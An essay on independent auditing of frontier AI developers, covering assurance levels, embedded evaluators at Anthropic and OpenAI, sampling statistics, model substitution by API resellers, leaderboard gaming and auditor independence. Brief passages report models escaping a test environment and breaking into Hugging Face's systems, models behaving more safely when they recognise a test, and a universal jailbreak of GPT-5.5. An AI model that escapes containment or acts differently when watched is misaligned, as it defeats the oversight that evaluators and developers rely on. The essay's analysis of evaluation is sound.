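Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) as a common scale for how much an audit of a frontier developer can establish. The levels measure how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

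| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of black-box access to several versions of a system; some internal documents | For example, that tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled prompting; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Yes |
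| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access; extensive documents; interviews with staff | That the company ran its evaluations as described and followed its own rules for a release | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Not yet; expected by early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of white-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | That the company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment | No; possibly early 2027 |
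| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including of computer hardware; unannounced inspections | That the company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it is trying to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | No; possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. They can find careless mistakes but would probably miss a lie. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They also confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, much as supplement certifiers buy bottles from shops to check what is actually being sold. The two highest levels are for audits that must be reliable even if the company is deliberately deceiving the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

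The higher levels also cover more of the company. A favourable test of one chatbot can be accurate and still mislead if the developer runs a riskier model internally. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may cause harm once another program lets it take a long series of actions. Strong protection for the public service does little good if thieves can copy the model from a badly secured server.

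The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It very roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the levels above several million dollars a year. It counts METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI among the first AAL-1 audits. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in demand for audits. However, they are open about how little the lowest level can show.

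### What changed during 2026

The main change since January is that a few evaluators have begun to work inside companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR drew on this exercise for its report on the four companies.

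In July and August, staff from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

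Longer arrangements followed. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access employees have. In November, METR's heavily redacted *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six evaluators to spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models try to undermine attempts to align or control them.

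Apollo's project is long enough for AAL-2 but covers a narrower set of questions than an AAL-2 audit would. Anthropic's arrangement with METR might come to resemble AAL-3 if it lasts for years and METR can examine whatever it chooses. These projects are less useful to ordinary customers than their depth suggests, because they mostly concern what AI does inside the company developing it. A bank buying a chatbot also needs to know whether it will reveal one client's details to another.

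Legislators have also started to require outside checks. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Illinois audit is closer to a check of procedures than to a test of a model.

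### One company with five credentials

Larkmoor, an imaginary company, sells an AI agent that handles insurance claims, built on a model it trained itself. Its website lists five credentials, all of them genuine:

- an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, after an auditor read its risk records and interviewed its managers;
- a product mark from a certifier that, like Nemko, reviews the development process;
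- a report from a consultant who checked its controls against published security guidelines;
- a B from a group that grades companies' published safety policies;
- a favourable review by a respected evaluator of its written argument that the model is not dangerous.

Nobody outside Larkmoor has ever queried the model. The ISO auditor would probably have asked how the company tests it, and might have refused the certificate if there were no procedure. But Larkmoor could have had a clear procedure and complete records for a test that consisted of 50 routine claims. In that case nobody, even at Larkmoor, would have checked whether a dishonest claimant can talk the agent into paying, or whether it gives different answers to people with foreign names.

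The credentials would still have some value, because a company that keeps good records and assigns responsibility for risks may well make fewer mistakes and can probably fix them faster. But the five checks overlap so much that they provide less assurance than five independent checks would. Most of them rely on Larkmoor's own account of its policies and procedures, so one misleading document could influence several of them at once.

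A competitor might have no certificates but let an outside evaluator attack its agent for a month, and then publish the finding that 8% of the attacks succeeded. Its customers would have outside evidence of how often the product fails under attack, which Larkmoor's customers lack. The competitor would still look worse than Larkmoor on a purchasing department's checklist.

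## Whether the thing tested is the thing sold

Larkmoor's competitor publicly reported that 8% of an evaluator's attacks on its agent succeeded. That figure helps customers only if the agent they buy behaves like the one the evaluator attacked. The figure could be accurate for the tested agent but not for the one on sale, because the company may have given the evaluator a version with stricter safeguards, or may have switched to a newer model or rewritten the agent's instructions since the test.

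Supplement laboratories have a similar problem. They destroy the pills they test, so customers take other pills, usually from other lots. How much a laboratory can infer about those pills depends on how many it tested and who picked them.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a share p of a maker's lots is bad, and a certifier tests n lots picked at random. Each lot passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If 10% of lots are bad, testing one lot misses the problem 90% of the time, and testing ten misses it 35% of the time. The certifier would need to test 29 lots for a 95% chance of finding a bad one.

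| Share of lots that are bad | Chance that 1 tested lot passes | That all 5 pass | That all 10 pass | That all 30 pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 3% | Under 0.1% |

A few tests can expose a maker whose lots are often bad, but they will often miss a maker that only occasionally produces a bad lot. If a certifier tested one random lot a year, a maker with 10% bad lots would have a 59% chance of a clean record after five years.

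The same formula applies to AI evaluations. Suppose a chatbot safely handles all 300 randomly chosen requests from an evaluator. Its failure rate could still be about 1%, because a chatbot with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. For a chatbot with a million conversations a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 daily failures. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure, so an evaluator needs about 30,000 such trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

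These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the tester samples at random from what customers will buy or ask. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to 300. An evaluator who samples only English requests learns little about the failure rate in Thai.

A deliberate attacker breaks the assumption of random sampling. If a model fails on one request in a million, a random sample of 300 will almost certainly miss that request, but an attacker can search for it and, once they find it, use it every time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that experts at AISI found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past its safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Even an attacker with no special skill can succeed by trying repeatedly. If each independent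 attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. For security, it's more useful to know how much time and skill the testers needed to break in than how often the model failed on random requests.

A seller who picks the sample breaks the assumption too. Suppose 90% of a maker's lots are bad. If the maker tests ten lots privately, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one good lot to send to the certifier. A random lot would pass only 10% of the time. The certifier's report would be accurate about the lot it received. It therefore matters that some supplement programmes choose their own samples.

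The product can also change without any dishonesty. A maker of protein powder might start buying its peas from another region, where the soil contains more lead. The label and the January certificate would stay the same, but the powder sold in June could contain several times as much lead. Testing every lot would catch this, while a yearly test might miss it for months.

### One model name, several products

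Customers usually know an AI product by the name of its model, but the seller can change the rest of the system overnight, including the model's instructions (the system prompt) and how long the model reasons before it answers.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, got worse in this way in the spring of 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the company made three changes to the product but did not alter the underlying models. A certificate for the models would therefore have remained accurate while the product got worse. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because the screen seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. On 16 April it added an instruction to be less wordy, which, together with other changes to the prompt, made the agent's code worse. It removed the instruction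 four days later. Anthropic also reported that its own evaluations had not at first reproduced the problems users were describing.

Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that some users suspected Anthropic had weakened the model to save computing power, which the company denied. In September 2025, after an earlier series of faults, Anthropic had written, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load", a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. But *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that those faults went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.

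Test conditions can also differ from conditions of use. According to OpenAI, when AISI raised a model's limit in a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A test limited to 10 million tokens would have understated what a determined user could do with the model.

A provider may also run a compressed copy of the model. The usual method, quantization, stores each of the model's numbers with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run but less exact. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) cites research in which compressed models kept the original's overall accuracy but changed many individual answers. If a copy misses six questions that the original got right and correctly answers six that the original missed, its benchmark score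 will be the same, but a customer who relied on the first six answers will have a worse product.

### Do providers serve the model they advertise?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so many companies may offer a model under the same name. Customers' software sends requests to the model and receives answers through an API. Each provider's API connection to a particular model is called an endpoint.

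*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta released. At 11 of the endpoints, the answers followed a different statistical pattern. This doesn't show that those answers were worse, since the difference may come from compression, further training or a hidden watermark. *Token Arena* (2026) measured quality at 19 endpoints for the model gpt-oss-120B. The best and worst differed by 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. Some of that gap may be luck, because the highest and lowest of 19 scores would differ even if the endpoints were identical.

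Endpoints also change over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. The team sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly between requests, so the team flagged only large and unusual shifts. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability.

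The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly. The study is good evidence that endpoints change without explanation, but not that providers secretly replace models with worse ones.

The evidence of replacement is stronger for unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They are popular in places such as China, where some American developers do not sell. The team identified 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a check that compares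 answers to selected questions with the known response patterns of different models. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues call some of these services' claims deceptive because the evidence suggests the services used a different model from the one they claimed, but don't claim to prove intent. The three services were popular, not a random sample, and the results don't cover official APIs.

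A provider could also use a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this. An auditor sends 200 requests, then uses a copy of the advertised model to measure how unlikely each answer is. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model leaves a few that stand out. When the researchers replaced 10% of the answers with another model's, the test detected the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 7% at each of 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model, and the requests cost less than 16 cents.

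But it almost always missed one source, an older Qwen model running on its developer's own platform. With longer answers, it never detected this model at a 10% share of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time at a 25% share. The researchers created all the mixtures themselves, so the results don't show how often real providers mix in another model.

### Publishing the best of many results

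Sellers can mislead buyers even with accurate tests of the right product, if they run many tests and publish only the best result. Suppose ten versions of a model are equally good, and each one's test score is its true quality plus a normally distributed random error. The highest of the ten scores will, on average, be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. Similarly, a supplement maker could send one powder to five equally reliable laboratories and post the lowest lead result, which would on average be about 1.2 standard deviations too low.

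*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents this opportunity at Chatbot Arena, then the best-known ranking of AI models. Visitors to the site enter a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts these votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. Developers could test unreleased models there and withhold the scores of any they dropped. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025.

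To see how much luck mattered, the team submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a gap of this size was not unusual. With errors that large, the best of ten identical copies would on average gain about 17 points from luck.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that any developer may test several versions, under a policy that has been public since March 2024, and that new votes after release soon remove the advantage. It estimates that a developer that tested 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

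LMArena is right about the paper's largest figure, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions. It comes from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues chose how much the versions' scores would vary. Elsewhere the paper gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions. By the bell-curve calculation, the versions' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second, so neither figure measures what happened on the leaderboard.

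LMArena also points out that some of the gain is real, because a developer that tests several versions can find out which one people prefer. That is fair if customers get the winning version, but with Llama 4 they did not. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena acknowledged that the version Meta entered was "customized" to appeal to human voters, and said that Meta should have made this clearer. It also added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard.

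Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several Cohere employees co-wrote the paper, Cohere enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its own ranking. But both agree that choosing the best of several scores biases the result until enough new votes arrive. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. That would warn buyers in the first days after a release, when the score probably gets the most attention.

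### Leaked questions and recognised tests

A model learns from text that may include the questions and answers of a public benchmark. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a 100-question test without having memorised the answers, but has memorised the answers to 20 of them. It will get those 20 right and about 48 of the other 80, for a score of about 68. This can happen without anyone cheating, because people post test questions online and developers collect training text there. An agent that can browse the web may also look up the answers during the test.

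Practising on similar questions can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Increasing the share of this data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the leaderboard itself. The objection is fair, but the experiment still illustrates how training can improve a test score much more than it improves the model.

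Some models also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, for example more safely. Apollo Research (2026) calls this evaluation awareness. A factory might similarly clean its machines before an announced inspection, but an AI developer may not know that its model is behaving differently. For such a model, 300 trials without a failure put a limit on the failure rate only in situations that look like tests. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't extend that limit to other situations.

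Evaluators can make tests more realistic and check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test. But *Best Practice*, guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure this.

### Buying from the shelf

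Supplement testers avoid many of these problems by buying bottles from shops. An AI evaluator can do the same by opening an ordinary customer account without telling the company. The evaluator would then get the product with its current instructions, safeguards and compression. It could check whether the results still hold by sending the same questions before release and again through this account.

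This wouldn't replace tests with special access, because an ordinary account won't reveal what a model could do without its safeguards. A dishonest provider might also recognise the evaluator's questions and send only those to the better model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work showing that developers can train a weaker model to pass as a stronger one in identity checks. A mathematical proof that an answer came from a particular model would be harder to fake. But Chauvin's team noted in 2025 that one such method took several minutes per proof for a fairly small model, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

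### Secret questions

Evaluators can reduce leakage by keeping their questions private. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, published a plan for a voluntary programme called AI Technology Evaluation (NIST, 2026). Organisations contribute unpublished data and a task, and developers submit models for NIST to score on them. NIST will post the results, with measures of uncertainty, on a public leaderboard. It hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests, but the programme began with three, and with results from one model.

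The three tests concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomic data and events in videos, so a bank could learn little from them about a chatbot. According to the programme's FAQ, a result is not an endorsement by NIST, and readers should not assume that a model will do as well on other tasks. Keeping the questions secret also does not ensure that a developer submits the same model it sells. The questions stay secret only if the developer never sees them, which is hard to guarantee when the model runs on the developer's own servers.

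### Expiry dates and retests

An expiry date limits how long a seller can use an old result, but the product may change well before that date. In a 2025 study, Chauvin found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, only 42% of endpoints would go a year without one, and 18% would go two years. The actual rate ranged from none at OpenAI to 2.2 a year at the provider Fireworks, and some changes were probably harmless. Still, a two-year mark on an AI product could easily remain in use after the tested version has changed.

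Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire automatically when those conditions change. For example, a finding might expire when the developer replaces the model or gives it access to email. This seems better than a fixed expiry date, if someone outside the company can tell when the conditions have changed.

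AISI suggests retesting a model after significant changes, such as new tools, further training or the ability to read longer documents, and when outsiders find new ways to get more out of it. But developers can't always tell in advance which changes are significant. For example, few people would have ordered a new safety evaluation because Anthropic asked Claude Code to be less wordy.

Cheap, frequent checks for changes to a model could help an evaluator decide when to run an expensive one. Chauvin's 2025 method would cost about 14 cents a year for hourly checks of one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. It works only when an API returns the model's probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints did on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models. The team's 2026 method needs only the model's answers. It looks for questions on which the model is almost evenly split between two next words, so that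 even a small change to the model can change which word it picks. Neither method can show whether a change made the product worse.

A customer also needs to know which version the evaluator tested. Supplement buyers can compare the lot number on a bottle with the one in the certifier's database, as USADA advises athletes to do. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a full description of the product tested. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, the software that runs it and its safeguards. If the seller published the same details for its current product, a customer could check whether it matched the one tested.

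## Who pays the tester and who may publish

A customer who has matched a test report to the product on sale still has to decide whether to believe it. The seller may have picked the tester, paid for the work, limited what the tester could see, and read the report before anyone else did. The report may be honest all the same, but each of these gives the seller a way to influence it. Auditor independence therefore depends on the answers to five questions:

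- Who chooses the tester? A seller who chooses can look for a lenient one.
- Who pays? A tester who hopes for more work from the seller has a reason to please it.
- Who controls access? A tester can't examine what the seller won't hand over.
- Who may publish? A seller who can block or cut a report can hide bad results.
- Who checks the tester? If nobody repeats any of the measurements, careless or dishonest work can go unnoticed for years.

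The table shows who pays some supplement and AI testers and who may publish their findings. One of these testers, Transluce, is a nonprofit research laboratory. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for a six-week project at OpenAI.

| Tester | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who controls access | Who may publish | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USP and NSF | The maker | The maker | The maker, for factories and records; nobody, for bottles in shops | The certifier lists approved products; USP gives test results only to the maker | Accreditation bodies, for some programmes; sports authorities, for sport seals |
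| Consumer Reports | The magazine itself | The magazine | Nobody, since its staff buy anonymously | The magazine | No formal body |
| AISI | The British government | The British government | The developer, before release | AISI | The British government |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Anthropic | METR, after redactions | No formal body |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce, after redactions, and only about released models | No formal body |

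The supplement certifiers seem the least independent in who chooses and pays them, but they can buy a maker's bottles in a shop without its permission. Transluce takes no fee but sees only what OpenAI agrees to show it. We could compare these arrangements better if we knew how much each kind of control changes what testers report.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from the western Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

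They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the treatment group, the team made several changes at once:

- It assigned auditors to plants at random.
- It paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of a careful audit.
- It sent independent technicians to repeat about a fifth of the auditors' readings.
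- In the second year, it also paid auditors more if the repeat readings showed that theirs were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

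Plants in the treatment group then polluted less. A survey after the second year found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. The drop was modest compared with the usual differences between plants, but most of it came from the worst polluters. These plants risked the most from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations.

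Plants were chosen at random for the new system, so both effects can be attributed to the package as a whole. Many auditors worked in both groups and reported more truthfully at the treatment plants, which largely rules out the explanation that the treatment group simply had more honest auditors.

The study can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat checks, because every treatment plant got all four together. The bonuses were introduced later, but for the whole treatment group, so the only way to judge their effect is to compare one year with the next, and other things may also have changed between those years.

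The parts are hard to separate because each makes lying less profitable for the auditor. Suppose an auditor gains G by passing a dirty plant and loses L if a repeat check exposes the lie. If the chance of a check is q, lying is profitable on average when G is greater than qL. With a one-in-five chance of a check, the loss has to be more than five times the gain to deter the auditor. Random assignment and central payment reduce G, because a plant can no longer reward a friendly auditor with next year's contract. Repeat checks raise q, and bonuses for accuracy raise L. Any one of these changes might have been enough alone, or they might have worked only in combination.

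The Gujarat experiment therefore does not prove that central payment works on its own. A fund that paid AI evaluators but never had anyone repeat their tests would copy only part of the experiment. The plants also had to accept an audit, whereas a supplement maker that dislikes a strict certifier can drop the seal. I expect the effect on honest reporting to carry over to a voluntary market more easily than the effect on pollution.

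### Shopping for a generous laboratory

In the legal cannabis market, sellers must have their products tested but may choose the laboratory. Many American states require producers to test their cannabis and label it with its content of THC, the main intoxicating ingredient. Customers often look for a high number, so a laboratory that reports higher potency can attract more business from producers, a problem known as laboratory shopping.

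*The Cannabinoid Content of Legal Cannabis in Washington State Varies Systematically Across Testing Facilities and Popular Consumer Products* (Jikomes and Zoorob, 2018) analysed the state's testing records and found that some laboratories consistently reported more THC than others, even after accounting for differences in the products they tested. A later study of Washington and Nevada (Zoorob, 2021) found a sudden jump in the number of products just above 20% THC, a round number that sellers have reason to favour but that has no biological significance.

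In *Uncomfortably high*, Schwabe and colleagues (2023) tested 23 cannabis samples from ten Colorado dispensaries and found that about 70% had at least 15% less THC than the label stated. This could be because laboratories inflated their results or because growers sent their strongest buds for testing. The consistent differences between laboratories are harder to explain by the growers' choice of samples.

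The three studies are indirect evidence that producers shop for laboratories, since none of them documented a producer leaving a laboratory because its numbers were too low. Still, their results are what one would expect if shopping were common. Laboratories would find it hard to stay honest, because a producer who wants a higher number needs to find only one laboratory that will report it. A supplement maker that buys its own certificates of analysis can shop for a low lead result in the same way. If a certifier picks the laboratory, the maker loses that choice but can still shop among certifiers.

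Large fees can also compromise a tester with a long-standing reputation. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen was sometimes auditing work it had helped to design. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

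Yet $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The firm could have survived losing Enron as a client, but the scandal destroyed it. The people who managed the account had more to lose from Enron's departure than the firm did, because Andersen rewarded them for keeping clients satisfied. A rule based only on one customer's share of a tester's total income could miss this kind of dependence. An AI evaluator's income may likewise look diversified even though one team's work depends entirely on a single developer.

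### Why access can matter more than fees

If a supplement laboratory has 200 clients who pay equal fees, and one leaves after failing a test, the laboratory loses 0.5% of its income. It can still buy that client's pills in a shop and test them. An AI evaluator that studies unreleased models from four developers loses a quarter of its subject matter if one of them shuts it out, even if that developer never paid it. It may also lose the inside knowledge that makes its public comments worth reading.

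Refusing a fee removes only part of a developer's influence over an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need good relations with developers to get access to future models, which could discourage them from publishing harsh findings. Without threatening anyone, a developer can offer three days of access instead of three weeks next time, or limit how many requests an evaluator can send per hour, and give a plausible technical reason for either.

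Evaluators have some leverage too. A developer that drops a well-known evaluator right after a critical report may appear to be hiding something, and a rival can invite the evaluator in. New evaluators have less of this protection. Nobody has run an experiment like the Gujarat one on access, so the claim that access matters more than fees rests on reasoning about incentives. That reasoning seems strong for examinations that need unreleased models or internal records, but weak for tests that anyone with a customer account can run.

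### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

METR worked under much tighter terms before October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter its conclusions.

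Even a veto that a developer rarely uses can distort what the public sees. Suppose evaluators complete 100 reviews, of which 70 are favourable and 30 unfavourable, and developers block 20 of the unfavourable ones. The public would then see 70 favourable reviews out of 80, or 88% instead of 70%, even if every published review were honest and complete. Evaluators who expect a veto may also soften their wording, and no reader could detect that from the finished text.

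*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the October arrangement removed the veto. Anthropic says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six employees use equipment and workspace that Anthropic supplies, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

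In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

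Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they have to trust its judgement on the most important points. Whether they should is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

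Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison is weak on this point, because a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor. But METR's published work weakens the charge that embedded evaluation is no check at all. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and accepted that conclusion only because of other evidence. It also criticised the company's use of a staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

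METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would be unlikely to have published either review. But two cases can't show what METR would do if a seriously damaging finding put its access at risk.

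### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI has also given evaluators more freedom over the past year. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with them. Evaluators had to submit their research to OpenAI for written approval before publishing it. The contracts also treated the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential.

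OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, in money or by subsidising their use of its models, and some declined. It said that no payment depended on the results. That is an important safeguard, but it doesn't remove the pressure that the Gujarat auditors faced, because an auditor paid a fixed fee for one audit would still want the next contract.

Under the principles for outside assessors that OpenAI set out in September 2026, developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Some delay makes sense because a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards is most useful to attackers before the developer closes it. But customers who sign a contract during the delay won't know about the problem. A fixed deadline would limit how long a developer could keep it from them.

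Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI agrees a scope with each. Its protocols also cover disputes, conversations with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest, the time before publication, and cooling-off periods, which generally restrict how soon people can move between a company and its assessors.

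The terms differ between the assessors. Transluce will study whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. It can ask for more access during the six weeks. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, apart from redactions of non-public information. But it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will examine at least one. The complete findings go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions.

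*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. Apollo calls these rights to explain the limits on its reporting "meta-transparency".

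METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The post also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but a possible sale is a conflict of interest that a rule about fees would not cover.

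### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reply

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Many safety researchers say the November programme is much narrower, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Von Arx also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

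OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question.

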